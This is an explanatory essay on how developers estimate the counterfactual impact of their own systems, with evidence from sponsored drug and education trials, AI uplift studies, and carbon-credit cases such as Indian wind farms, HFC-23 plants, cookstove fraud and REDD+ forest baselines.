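# Can developers reliably estimate the counterfactual impact of their own systems?

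## What a counterfactual estimate is and how it goes wrong

The counterfactual impact of a system is the outcome with the system minus the outcome there would have been without it. Organisations routinely make claims about such impacts. A forest project sells credits for trees that loggers would otherwise have cut, an electricity utility collects a bonus for power its customers did not use, an employer attributes layoffs to software, and an AI laboratory states how much its model speeds up research or how little it would help someone build a weapon. Often the only estimate comes from the developer, meaning whoever built, sells or runs the system or project. The developer usually gains more from one answer than from another.

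The counterfactual is what would have happened without the system. Developers estimate the system's impact by subtracting the counterfactual from what did happen. Most problems with these estimates arise because nobody ever observes the counterfactual.

### The half that nobody observes

The usual formal definition comes from *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986), which writes the effect of a treatment t on a unit u, relative to an alternative c, as Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), where Y is the outcome of interest. A unit, such as a patient, a power station or a programmer, can receive t or c but not both at once, so one of the two terms is always missing. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The definition also makes every effect relative to a specific alternative, which impact claims often leave unstated. "Without the system" could mean with nothing at all, with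 last year's tool or with a competitor's product, and each gives a different number.

The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a handbook for people who evaluate public programmes, uses the same subtraction and points out that evaluators can measure the first term but have to estimate the second, the baseline. A developer estimating its own system's impact therefore chooses the baseline itself.

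A small error in the baseline can cause a much larger percentage error in the estimated impact. Suppose a project emits 80 units of greenhouse gas in a year. Its developer claims that emissions would have been 130 without the project, when the true counterfactual is 90. The claimed saving is 130 − 80 = 50, and the real saving is 90 − 80 = 10. The baseline is 44% too high, which makes the claimed saving five times the real one.

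Subtraction magnifies the error because the whole baseline error of 40 is added to a real saving of only 10. If the project had cut emissions to 10, the real saving would have been 80 and the claim 120, so the same baseline error would have inflated the claim by only half. The smaller the real impact is relative to the baseline, the more a modest error matters. An error in the other direction can hide a real saving. With a baseline of 75, which is 17% too low, the same useful project would appear to have added 5 units of emissions.

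Carbon markets use this arithmetic. Under GHG Protocol's *Land Sector and Removals Guidance* (2026), part of a widely used set of greenhouse gas accounting rules, credits are based on impacts relative to counterfactual baseline scenarios. Carbon programmes commonly also require additionality, which means that a project would not have gone ahead without the payment it receives. Open Risk Manual's *GHG Project Additionality* explains that they require this because many projects that reduce emissions would happen without any credit programme. If the project in the example was going ahead anyway, emissions without the payment would also have been 80, so the payment did not reduce them.

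In AI, the matching term is uplift, the improvement in a person's or team's performance caused by access to an AI model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word implies improvement, although a treatment effect can be negative, zero or positive. The same paper found that leading AI organisations use the word in conflicting ways. OpenAI, for example, has applied it to differences between model versions, with no human performance involved. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 16 people who run uplift experiments, calls "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies, including a trial with programmers, find no improvement.

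### Incentives, misjudgement and selection

A claim can be wrong because the developer has an incentive to misreport or makes an honest mistake, or because of a selection effect, a distortion caused by differences between the cases measured and those left out. A claim can easily have more than one of these problems, but they need different remedies.

Medicine has some of the cleanest evidence on incentives, since different funders have often tested the same drugs against each other. Wyeth funded fourteen trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) extended this comparison to all the antidepressant and antipsychotic trials she could obtain. A drug looked 49% more effective in trials its maker sponsored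 than in trials against the same alternatives that its maker didn't sponsor.

All of those trials were randomized and double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment. Oostrom examined recorded features of the trials, such as dosage, length and type of patient, and found no sign that sponsors had tilted the design. Most of the gap arose because trials with results that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when she added unpublished trials, and it was smaller after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. The sponsors' incentive could therefore bias the published evidence even if each trial was run honestly.

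Education shows a similar pattern. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations of the same school programmes and found average effects 1.7 times as large when the developer had run or paid for the study. Wolf and her colleagues found some evidence that developers suppress disappointing results, but they were unsure how much of the difference this explains. Wolf did not attribute all of the difference to cheating. "Developers are proud of their products. They believe in them," she told The Hechinger Report for *The dark side of education research*.

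Developers can misjudge their system's impact honestly, and removing their financial stake would not fix this. They may underrate the system as well as overrate it. One way to distinguish honest misjudgement from misreporting is to ask people who gain nothing from the answer. If these people err in the same direction by a similar amount, money is probably not the main cause.

Selection can also bias an estimate much earlier, when people decide whether to use a system. The World Bank's handbook describes a hypothetical job-training scheme whose participants later earn twice as much as the young people who didn't enroll. Those who enrolled were probably more motivated and would have earned more anyway. An AI company has the same problem if it compares its most enthusiastic users with everyone else.

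### Why honest estimates still run high

Even if a developer has no wish to mislead and its method is right on average, its claims will still tend to be too high if it acts only on the favourable estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whoever picks the best-looking of several uncertain options should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when the estimate for each option is unbiased.

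EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their illustration, in which three options are all truly worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. Any single estimate is as likely to fall below zero as above it, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Whoever picks that option will, on average, expect 0.85 and get zero, because picking the highest estimate favors options whose value was overestimated.

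The fault lies in the naive estimate of what a choice is worth, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), though the choice itself may be sensible. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) express this as an identity in *Valuing Winners*. If two versions of a product have true values of 10 and 12 but estimates of 15 and 11, the developer ships the first. Its estimate is 5 above its own true value and 3 above the true value of the better version. The difference of 2 is the regret, the loss from shipping the wrong version. If the estimates had been 11 and 15, the developer would have shipped the right version, with no regret, but still overestimated its value by 3.

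Technology companies constantly face this problem because they run many randomized tests on their products and launch the changes that score well. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains that when companies select on noisy results, changes that do nothing can look successful. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on the design of such tests, cites work by Lee and Shen showing that a firm can overstate its total impact by adding up only the experiments with significant results.

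Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what similar projects have usually achieved. If past effects centre on zero and vary about as much as the measurement error does, the best guess is half the raw estimate. Berman and colleagues compared several corrections and found that none was best in every case. Some add so much uncertainty that a manager can no longer tell whether the new version is better than the old one, and when the true difference between the options is large, the raw estimate performs best. The overstatement is most serious when real effects are small relative to the noise, and a baseline error also does the most harm when real effects are small.

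### How outsiders fill in the missing half

An outsider who distrusts the developer's baseline has to build another one. The World Bank's handbook uses invented data to show how much an estimate depends on the method. In the example, a government tests a health insurance subsidy in 100 villages and will extend it nationally only if it cuts yearly health spending by at least $9 a person.

| Baseline for the enrolled households, who now spend $7.8 a person | Estimated saving | Meets the $9 target? |
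|---|---|---|
| Their own spending before the programme ($14.4) | $6.6 | No |
| Spending by households that did not enrol ($21.8) | $13.9 | Yes |
| Spending by households that did not enrol, adjusted for recorded differences | $9.4 | Barely |

The subsidy and the survey are the same in every row. Anyone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the baseline, and could plausibly defend that choice.

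Before-and-after comparison is the cheapest method, and its main weakness is that other things change in the meantime. In another of the handbook's examples, farmers receive small loans for fertiliser and their rice yield rises from 1,000 to 1,100 kilograms per hectare. The loans added more than 100 kilograms if the second year brought a drought, and less if the weather improved. Projecting an earlier trend forward accounts for steady growth but fails when something breaks the trend.

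Matched comparison groups avoid this problem by using similar people, firms or forests that went through the same period without the system. But evaluators can match only on what somebody recorded. Adjusting for recorded differences between households lowered the estimate in the table from $13.9 to $9.4. Nobody can tell from those data how much further it would have fallen if the survey had also recorded, for example, how much each family worried about its health.

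A randomized trial assigns access by chance, so the groups with and without the system differ on average in nothing else. As Holland explains, the trial estimates the average effect over a population, E(Y_t) − E(Y_c), rather than the effect on any one unit. This is the strongest method available, and its main weakness is that the result applies only to the people, tasks and version tested. That is a serious limit with AI. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described models that changed silently during a study, participants whose expectations affected their performance because they knew they had AI, and control groups that could open a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so an "internet only" control group is no longer a clean comparison.

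Researchers disagree about what such trials should produce. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded after trial runs that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, and argued for describing in detail how people work with the system. Such descriptions help in understanding a risk, but they don't provide a number to compare with a developer's claim.

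BetterEvaluation's *Compare results to the counterfactual* notes that some evaluators go further and argue that an accurate counterfactual may be impossible to construct in turbulent, complex situations. This objection has some force for a technology that changes by the month, and it applies equally to developers' and outsiders' estimates.

### The case for asking the developer

Holland described a way to identify causes without a comparison group. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on can conclude that the switch caused it, because the lamp was stable beforehand. Likewise, an engineer who has studied a piece of equipment closely can use yesterday's reading as today's counterfactual. This assumes that the equipment would have stayed the same without the intervention, which is strictly speaking untestable but often a good assumption. Whoever built the equipment is usually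 best placed to judge it.

Developers also have practical advantages. They hold the usage data, they know when they changed the system, which outside researchers often have to guess, and they can freeze a version for the length of a study. They can measure before release, while the answer can still affect the decision. Asking them is also cheaper than the alternatives. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage drug trial at $35 million and industry's share of trial funding at around 70%, so much of the evidence on medicines would not exist without company money. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that companies often release products in phases anyway, which would yield a comparison group at almost no extra cost with a little coordination.

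Rejecting self-estimates on principle would therefore be a mistake. Whether to rely on one depends on whether it is accurate, whether the direction of its error is predictable, and whether someone else can check it. Accuracy matters most, but an inaccurate estimate can still be useful if it always errs in the same direction. Oostrom argues that readers should substantially discount results for sponsored drugs. Similarly, a school district could divide a developer's claimed effect by 1.7, although an average correction may be badly wrong for any one product.

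Checking an estimate requires the developer to disclose the baseline, the data and the method, and in AI this disclosure is often missing or incomplete. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. One interviewee complained that the reports laboratories publish alongside their models often leave out whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

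## Carbon credits: showing that a project would not have happened anyway

Carbon markets have required developers to write down and defend a counterfactual for more than twenty years. The largest programme, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), was set up under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. It let industrialised countries meet part of their emissions targets by paying for reductions in developing countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project had avoided. In their research review *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) write that the CDM had more rigorous oversight than any other credit programme of its time. It had standard methods, a written case for every project, outside audits and a UN board that could refuse applicants. It is therefore a good test of how far such checks can correct a developer's own estimate.

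Errors in this market can directly increase total emissions, because the buyer of a credit may emit an extra tonne in return even if the project avoided no emissions.

### How a project earned credits

*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The developer wrote a design document describing the project and arguing that it was additional. An authority in the host country (in India, the environment ministry) decided whether the project met the CDM's requirements. An outside firm accredited by the CDM's Executive Board then checked the additionality claim, a step known as validation. The developer hired and paid this firm. If the Board approved the project, the developer started receiving credits once an auditor had confirmed, for example, that a wind farm was generating electricity.

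Developers of renewable energy projects mainly used an investment test to show additionality. They forecast the project's annual return with and without income from credits, and compared both figures with a benchmark return. A project passed if its return exceeded the benchmark only with the credits. Suppose the benchmark is 12%, and the developer forecasts 11% without credits and 13% with them. The project passes, but if the developer has slightly underestimated the wind and the true return without credits is 12.5%, it would have been worth building anyway. Developers could also use a barrier test, arguing that something other than a low return, such as unfamiliar technology, would have stopped the project.

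Calel and colleagues note that the design documents often relied on subjective arguments or left out the data behind the calculations. Even when a developer supplied the details, the authorities had no way to verify them.

The developer then calculated the baseline. For a wind farm, this meant multiplying the electricity generated by the average emissions per megawatt-hour of the power plants on the same grid. A farm that produces 100,000 megawatt-hours a year, on a grid that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, would earn 90,000 credits a year. This calculation is fairly easy to check because electricity meters are accurate. The additionality decision matters much more, because a farm that would have gone ahead anyway should earn no credits.

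### What a leaky test lets through

A test can classify most applicants correctly and still approve mostly projects that would have happened anyway. Suppose 1,000 projects apply and 200 of them are additional. The test passes 80% of the additional projects (160) and wrongly passes 30% of the other 800 (240). It classifies 720 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, but only 40% of the 400 projects it passes are additional.

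If a share p of applicants is additional, and the test passes a fraction a of those and a fraction b of the rest, the additional share of approved projects is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). With the numbers above, passing every additional project would raise this share only from 40% to 45%. Halving the fraction of non-additional projects that pass, from 30% to 15%, would raise it from 40% to 57%.

The result also depends heavily on who applies. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants are additional, only 23% of those that pass the same test are additional. Developers who were going to build anyway have every reason to apply, since the credits would pay them for doing so. The additional share also falls when a technology gets cheaper. Romm and colleagues report that most renewable energy projects stopped needing credits as costs fell in the 2010s. They also cite a 2016 analysis for the European Commission,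 whose analysts judged that 85% of the CDM projects covered were unlikely to deliver reductions that were both additional and correctly measured, and that only 2% were highly likely to. The CDM's performance had declined over time, which the analysts attributed to a growing share of projects with doubtful additionality.

Better measurement wouldn't necessarily keep out projects that would have happened anyway. Romm and colleagues describe research that matched CDM applications from Chinese manufacturers with data on the same firms. It concluded that such projects can be approved even when monitoring of the technology and of baseline emissions is close to perfect, because the regulator cannot see all the developer's reasons for investing. A firm might replace a furnace to save fuel or to please its customers, and only the firm knows whether those reasons would have been enough without the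 credits.

An auditor could question the developer about this, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The same was true in Joint Implementation, a related scheme for countries that had their own Kyoto targets. Romm and colleagues report that one firm there audited the projects behind 78% of the credits. In a random sample, 77% of the projects that firm approved had made implausible claims of additionality, compared with 12% of those approved by other auditors. Developers may have preferred a lenient firm, although the firm may have received weaker projects. Experiments in other industries have tested whether changing who pays auditors changes what they report.

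### Wind farms that would have gone ahead anyway

Calel and colleagues wanted to know how many projects the CDM had wrongly approved. They studied wind power in India because the CDM should have done well there. The country had almost none in 2000, and the main obstacle seemed to be the high upfront cost, which income from credits could help to cover. Its wind capacity then grew more than twentyfold, and CDM projects supplied nearly half of the capacity that developers added up to 2013.

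The researchers compared farms completed in the same state and year rather than estimating each farm's return. These farms faced the same electricity prices, taxes and policies. If a farm with CDM support was larger, windier and closer to the grid than one that went ahead without support, it must have looked more profitable, so its developer would very likely have built it without the credits.

One example is a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, which a developer completed with CDM support in 2011. A 7.5-megawatt farm was built without support in the same year at Surajbari, ten miles away. The Surajbari site offered about 5% less power per unit of capacity and was three miles farther from a substation, so if the farm there was worth building without credits, the one at Jangi was too.

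Of the 476 CDM wind farms in the data, 257 had at least one inferior neighbour of this kind. Those farms accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind projects. This is a minimum for the share of credits that went to farms that would have gone ahead anyway, since some farms without an inferior neighbour might have done so too. If polluters used all the credits from the 257 farms, global emissions were about 28 million tonnes higher as a result.

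The researchers checked whether some hidden disadvantage of the supported farms, such as more expensive loans, could explain the result. They looked for differences in road access, terrain, bank branches and developers' experience, and found little that would explain it. They also tested their method on about 200 approved projects that could not be matched to any finished farm, probably in many cases because the developer gave up on an unprofitable plan. If the method correctly identifies profitable farms, it should flag few of these. It flagged 6.8% of them, compared with 54% of the farms that developers completed.

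A second objection is that the remaining CDM farms might have helped the whole industry grow, and so saved more than their credits claimed. To make up for the others, they would need to have saved 2.12 tonnes per credit. This would mean that they caused half of all the wind capacity India built without CDM support, which seems implausible.

Calel and colleagues also simulated a lottery that assigned CDM support at random among the farms in their data. In 996 of 1,000 draws, the lottery gave fewer credits to obviously profitable farms than the CDM had. The comparison covers only obviously profitable farms, because every unsupported farm in the pool had gone ahead without credits. Still, it suggests that the screening was worse than random selection. The researchers attribute this to Indian officials favouring projects that would contribute most to national development, which tended to be large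 farms in good locations, the farms that least needed help. The Executive Board had limited ability to reject the projects host countries sent it, because it was short of resources and politically constrained.

### Factories that made more waste in order to destroy it

Some projects legitimately passed the additionality test but still earned far too many credits. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a common refrigerant. Destroying it costs money and earns nothing, so without credits or regulation a factory would normally release it. But the scheme paid factories for every tonne they destroyed, so a factory could earn more by producing more of the gas.

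Chinese and Russian factories ran overtime to generate waste gas that they could earn credits for destroying, according to research that Calel and colleagues describe, because the credits were worth much more than the refrigerant. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) reports that two CDM plants generated less waste gas when they could not claim credits for it, and that Russian plants under Joint Implementation abruptly generated more when extra waste began to earn extra credits. Some of the Russian plants were destroying SF6, a potent greenhouse gas, and their waste exceeded standard international values by up to 85 times.

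A plant that would normally produce 68 tonnes of waste gas might produce 100, destroy all of it and claim credit for 100, when the real reduction is 68. Holland noted, as described in the first section, that an engineer can sometimes use yesterday's reading as today's counterfactual. That works only if nobody runs the equipment differently in order to change the reading.

This is some of the most convincing evidence against any group of credits, because each plant is compared with itself and the timing matches the change in the rules. It was also relatively easy to act on. The CDM's Executive Board revised the calculation method, although most plants never applied the new version because demand for credits had collapsed and they had stopped issuing them. Calel and colleagues point out that regulators could also ban polluters from using credits from these plants. Wind power is harder to deal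 with, since a wind farm that needed the credits looks much like one that didn't.

### How much of the credited reduction was real

Probst and colleagues screened a very large body of literature on several project types for studies with a credible comparison. They found 14 such studies, covering 2,346 carbon projects. These projects accounted for almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all that the main programmes had ever issued. To help explain the results, they also used 51 studies of similar interventions that had not issued credits, such as stove distribution by charities.

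For each project type, the researchers estimated the share of credits that represented real reductions as A × I / C, where C is the number of credits issued, I is the reduction achieved against a corrected baseline, and A ranges from 0 for a project that would have gone ahead anyway to 1 for one that is fully additional. Overall, they estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions.

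| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 0% | Finances of Chinese projects with and without CDM support |
| Improved forest management | 0% | 106 US projects under California's rules |
| Cookstoves | 11% | 51 recalculated projects and one randomized trial |
| SF6 destruction | 16% | Two Russian projects |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | 48 projects compared with similar forest elsewhere |
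| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | A handful of plants, compared with their own past or uncredited output |

The 16% is an average weighted by credits, so the largest project types affect it most. Romm and colleagues note that wind power and the two kinds of forest project account for 722 million of the 812 million credits that Probst and colleagues judged not to be real. No study of landfill gas, which Romm and colleagues regard as one of the sounder project types, met the criteria. The 16% therefore can't be assumed to hold for landfill gas projects, or for any other type missing from the table.

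The two zeros also deserve some caution. In both cases the underlying studies found no statistically significant effect, which Probst and colleagues entered as no effect, although the studies could have missed a real one. For wind they relied on a study of China and left out the Indian results, because those gave only a minimum for the share of bad credits. On the Indian evidence alone, up to 48% of wind credits could be genuine.

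Outsiders may overstate the problem in general. Calel and colleagues observe that earlier researchers tended to look for failures where they most expected to find them, citing HFC-23 as an example, which creates a selection effect in the critics' evidence. Several members of Probst's team had also written studies that the team pooled, so they had a stake of their own, though a much smaller one than a developer's.

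Probst and colleagues nevertheless think the true share is probably lower than they estimated, because other omissions inflate the estimate. The estimates leave out the risk that a protected forest later burns down and the possibility that two projects claim the same reduction. The larger of the two cookstove studies also did not test additionality.

I would put little weight on the exact figure.

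The tendency to overclaim is much harder to dispute. Some projects delivered more than they claimed, but the great majority delivered less, and no project type delivered close to 100% of what it claimed.

### Cookstoves

Cookstove projects give households a more efficient stove and claim credit for the wood they no longer burn. The developer calculates the saving by multiplying several quantities, including how many households use the stove, how many days they use it, how much fuel it saves, and what share of the wood comes from forests that are not growing back. Any exaggerations multiply too, so if four such factors are each 75% too high, the claimed saving is more than nine times the true one, although each assumption might look defensible on its own.

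The actual overestimate seems to be about that large. The bigger of the two studies behind the cookstove figure recalculated the reductions from 51 projects using values from the scientific literature, and found that they had achieved only 10.9% of what they claimed. Probst and colleagues blame loose rules for estimating the share of non-renewable wood, how much people use the new and old stoves, and how much fuel this saves. Most methods rely on occasional surveys, and people tend to tell the surveyor what they think the developer wants to hear. But the standard emission factors tend to produce too few credits.

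The other study was a randomized trial of a CDM-approved project in India. Of 187 households, 96 received a new stove, and their firewood use did not differ significantly from that of the rest. Four in ten of the households with a new stove kept using their old one. The researchers thought some families might also have been cooking larger meals. A trial of this size could easily miss a modest saving, but it directly tested the assumption that people who receive a better stove burn less wood.

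The certifier Gold Standard's method of metering stove or fuel use directly has the lowest risk of overcrediting. The measurement replaces the developer's guess about household behaviour, but someone still has to estimate what the household would have burned without the stove.

None of this requires anyone to lie, but the case of C-Quest Capital, a US company that ran cookstove projects in Africa and Southeast Asia, concerns alleged deliberate misreporting. In October 2024 federal prosecutors charged its former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, and its former head of carbon accounting, Tridip Goswami, with fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described the allegations in *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*. In August 2021, surveys in Malawi and Zambia indicated about half the emissions reductions the company had expected.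 "This is a disaster for us," Newcombe allegedly wrote. Prosecutors say the executives then agreed to alter the results and had an outsider fill in false survey forms. Staff also allegedly repaired or rebuilt broken and missing stoves in the survey samples, then reported them as working.

C-Quest's former chief operating officer, Jason Steele, pleaded guilty. Prosecutors did not charge the company, because it had reported the misconduct itself, cooperated and agreed to cancel credits. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, brought parallel cases that it described as its first for fraud in the voluntary carbon credit market (CFTC, 2024). C-Quest and Steele admitted the conduct the regulator alleged, and the company agreed to pay $1 million, according to MLex's *US CFTC files first voluntary carbon credits fraud cases* (2024).

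Newcombe denies the allegations. His spokesperson blamed an investor's attempt to take over the company, according to reddmonitor's *C-Quest files for bankruptcy*. A judge postponed the trial in December 2024 while Newcombe had cancer treatment, and Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Next Newcombe hearing set for 2026 due to former CEO's health* (2025) reported a further delay.

Verra, the largest certifier in the voluntary market, suspended and reviewed the company's projects. Newcombe had sat on Verra's board until the end of 2023. Verra found that the 22 projects it had finished reviewing had received 5,004,915 credits too many, and it cancelled that number. Those projects had received about 15.8 million credits in total, roughly 1.5 times what the rules allowed. The worst of the large projects, in Malawi, had received 1.9 times what it was allowed.

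The recalculation of 51 ordinary cookstove projects, which involved no allegation of fraud, found a ratio of about nine. The two figures measure different things because Verra corrected only the data, while the researchers also questioned Verra's rules. Even so, the comparison suggests that assumptions the rules allow inflate cookstove credits far more than C-Quest's alleged fraud did. Prosecuting people who falsify surveys is worthwhile but would leave most of the overcrediting in place.

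### Changing the rules

Crediting bodies have mostly responded by excluding project types or tightening methods. Verra and Gold Standard stopped registering grid-connected renewable projects in most countries in 2019. But Romm and colleagues found that projects already registered continued to earn credits, and that a newer certifier, the Global Carbon Council, accepts the kinds of project that the older ones turn away. Certifiers earn money for each credit they issue, and many buyers want cheap credits, so a strict certifier risks losing business.

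Stricter methods can avoid giving projects too many credits. Nitric acid factories emit nitrous oxide, another greenhouse gas, and older CDM methods left it very uncertain how much the factories would have emitted without a project. According to Probst and colleagues, a newer method probably credits these factories for less than they actually cut. The regulator still cannot observe the counterfactual any better than before, but it has chosen a baseline that is likely to be too low. As a result, some worthwhile projects may no longer be profitable.

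The CDM no longer accepts new projects. Its successor, a UN crediting mechanism under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, approved its first credits in February 2026, for a cookstove project in Myanmar run by South Korea's Climate Change Foundation. UN officials praised the standards as robust. The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026) reports that critics soon argued the project overstated its emissions savings. Because of the civil war, auditors have at times relied on a few Zoom interviews to check whether people use the stoves. The foundation replied that its local staff monitor the project well and that the UN had approved remote audits. The UN supervisory body is due to consider the complaints in February 2027.

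There are some signs that carbon credits are being treated more strictly. I am Renew's *Korean Utilities Have 6.4 Million Tonnes of Risky Cookstove Credits* (2026) reports that a UN body has marked down one cookstove project's credits by about 40%, although a European watchdog puts the true figure far lower still. But VoxDev, where economists summarise their research, warns that the Paris mechanism and new national schemes in China and India all allow trading under rules similar to the CDM's.

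In the voluntary market, the main reform is a quality label from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an independent standards body. A credit qualifies if the Council has approved both the programme that issued it and the method behind it. In August 2024 the Council refused the label to existing renewable energy methods because their additionality tests were too weak. In October 2025 it approved six more methods for projects that remove carbon from the air. The label helps buyers avoid the worst methods. But it applies to a whole method, so buyers cannot use it to judge whether a particular developer's survey was honest or whether a particular project needed the money.

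Romm and colleagues call the quality problems of many of the most popular project types intractable, and doubt that reform can fix them. They would limit credits to the few types with a strong case, especially durable carbon dioxide removal. They suggest other funding for forest conservation and renewable energy, including "contribution claims", in which a company says it helped pay for a project but does not subtract the project's estimated emissions cuts from its own emissions. A wrong counterfactual would then waste some of the company's money, but no one could use it to justify polluting more.

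## Forest carbon credits: predicted deforestation against comparison forests

A wind farm's baseline is fairly easy to calculate, and the hard part is knowing whether the developer would have built it anyway. The baseline matters more for a protected forest, because the number of credits depends on how many of the trees still standing would otherwise have been cut down. The developer might earn those credits by paying for patrols or by helping local farmers earn a living without clearing land.

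Most of these projects in tropical countries are called REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. They supplied two-thirds of the 227.7 million forest and land-use credits traded in 2021, according to *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023).

### Choosing which forest to predict from

The developer predicts how many hectares people would clear each year without the project, subtracts the hectares they actually cleared, and multiplies the difference by the carbon stored in each hectare. Suppose a project protects 100,000 hectares, and its developer predicts that people would clear 1%, or 1,000 hectares, in a year. They clear only 200, so the developer claims credit for saving 800. If they would really have cleared 0.3%, or 300 hectares, without the project, it saved 100 hectares and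 the claim is eight times too high.

West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, examined the four prediction methods behind most projects that Verra has certified. A project site is almost entirely forest when the project begins, so its own past losses are close to zero and make a poor guide. Developers instead measured losses in a wider reference region, usually over the previous ten years. In the simplest case, they scaled the result to the size of the project:

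baseline hectares per year = hectares lost per year in the reference region × (project area ÷ reference region area)

The rules put some limits on the choice of region. One method required features such as slope and elevation to be within about 10% of the project's values, another allowed 20%, and a third set no range. The two most popular methods also used a risk map to assign the predicted clearing to the riskiest land first, and counted only the clearing that fell inside the project. Several kinds of model can produce such a map, and equally valid maps can show the clearing in different places. The developer earns more from a map that puts more of the clearing inside the project.

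West, Bomfim and Haya applied all four methods to four existing projects. On average, the highest baseline for a project was more than 14 times the lowest, so a developer could greatly increase its credits without breaking any rules.

Predicted deforestation depends on the reference period as well as the place. Brazil began to crack down on forest clearing in 2004, and losses fell sharply until 2012. Developers who based their predictions on the years before the crackdown probably attributed some of the government's reductions to their own projects. Many projects in other countries also claimed to have started well before they were certified. The reference period ends when the project starts, so the choice of start date changes the reference period too.

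Developers tended to choose reference regions that were easier to clear than their own forests. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) checked the 17 projects that had published maps of these regions. One project in Peru was on average 25.5 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, while its reference region was 13.8 hours away. The region was 78% forested, compared with 95% for the project. Loggers and farmers can reach such land more easily, so its forest losses are weak evidence of what a remote forest would lose.

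The credit-rating firm Calyx Global calls this gerrymandering in *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD*. That may be right for some projects, but West and colleagues also offer innocent explanations. Developers may have trusted alarming historical trends, and the rules usually fixed a baseline for ten years, which discouraged them from updating it. The records don't show which explanation applies to which project.

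### Building a comparison forest

An outsider can measure what happened to similar forests that nobody protected, instead of predicting deforestation. West and colleagues did this with synthetic control, a method that compares each project with a weighted mix of other areas.

They placed 1,000 circles, each the same size as the project, at random across the country. They kept those whose surroundings had been losing forest about as fast as the land within 10 kilometres of the project. They then weighted these areas so that the mix matched the project as closely as possible on past deforestation and features such as slope and elevation.

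Suppose a project area lost 14 hectares of forest a year before it was protected, and two unprotected areas lost 10 and 20. A weighted average of the two, with 60% weight on the first and 40% on the second, is also 14. After the project starts, beef prices rise and the unprotected areas lose 20 and 30 hectares a year, so the weighted average rises to 24. If the project area loses 18, the project has saved 6 hectares a year. A before-and-after comparison would have made the project look harmful, because the area's annual loss rose from 14 hectares to 18.

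To check the method, the researchers built a mix of comparison forests using only the first half of the years before the project, then tested whether it tracked deforestation in the project area during the second half. They also ran placebo tests, applying the same method to areas with no project. Any "savings" there must be noise, so a real project's savings have to be larger to count as evidence of an effect.

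The version of the study published in *Science* in August 2023 covered 26 sites belonging to 24 projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. Only eight sites showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. For 18 projects, the researchers could compare the result with the developer's own baseline. The developers of these projects had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the reductions in deforestation estimated from the comparison forests justified only about 6% of them.

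The estimate treats a project as having prevented no deforestation unless the reduction was statistically significant, which lowers the share of credits it supports. By late 2021, buyers had used 14.6 million of these projects' credits to offset emissions, almost three times as many as the comparison supported.

### How far the objections change the result

An early version of the study had already contributed to newspaper reports that many forest credits were "worthless", according to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023). Verra, which had certified the projects, replied to the published paper within a day in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023). Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues criticised the paper in more detail in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023) and called for it to be retracted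 or heavily revised. They had interests of their own, since Mitchard works for a company called Space Intelligence as well as for the University of Edinburgh, and one co-author sat on a Verra advisory group.

The easiest objection to test is about the study's arithmetic. Mitchard and colleagues point out that the study compared real savings with the 89 million credits developers had forecast, rather than the roughly 65 million the projects had received. They also found an error in the conversion from hectares to credits. Correcting both would raise the share of credits backed by real savings from 6.1% to 9.8%.

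They also object to the satellite data. Every satellite map misses some clearing and shows some that never happened. If a map detects a share R_d of real clearing and wrongly marks a share R_f of intact forest as cleared, the measured difference between two areas is the true difference multiplied by (R_d − R_f). For the map that West and colleagues used, this factor is about 0.83 in wet tropical forest and 0.11 in drier parts of Africa, so the map would understate a project's saving by about 17% and 89% respectively.

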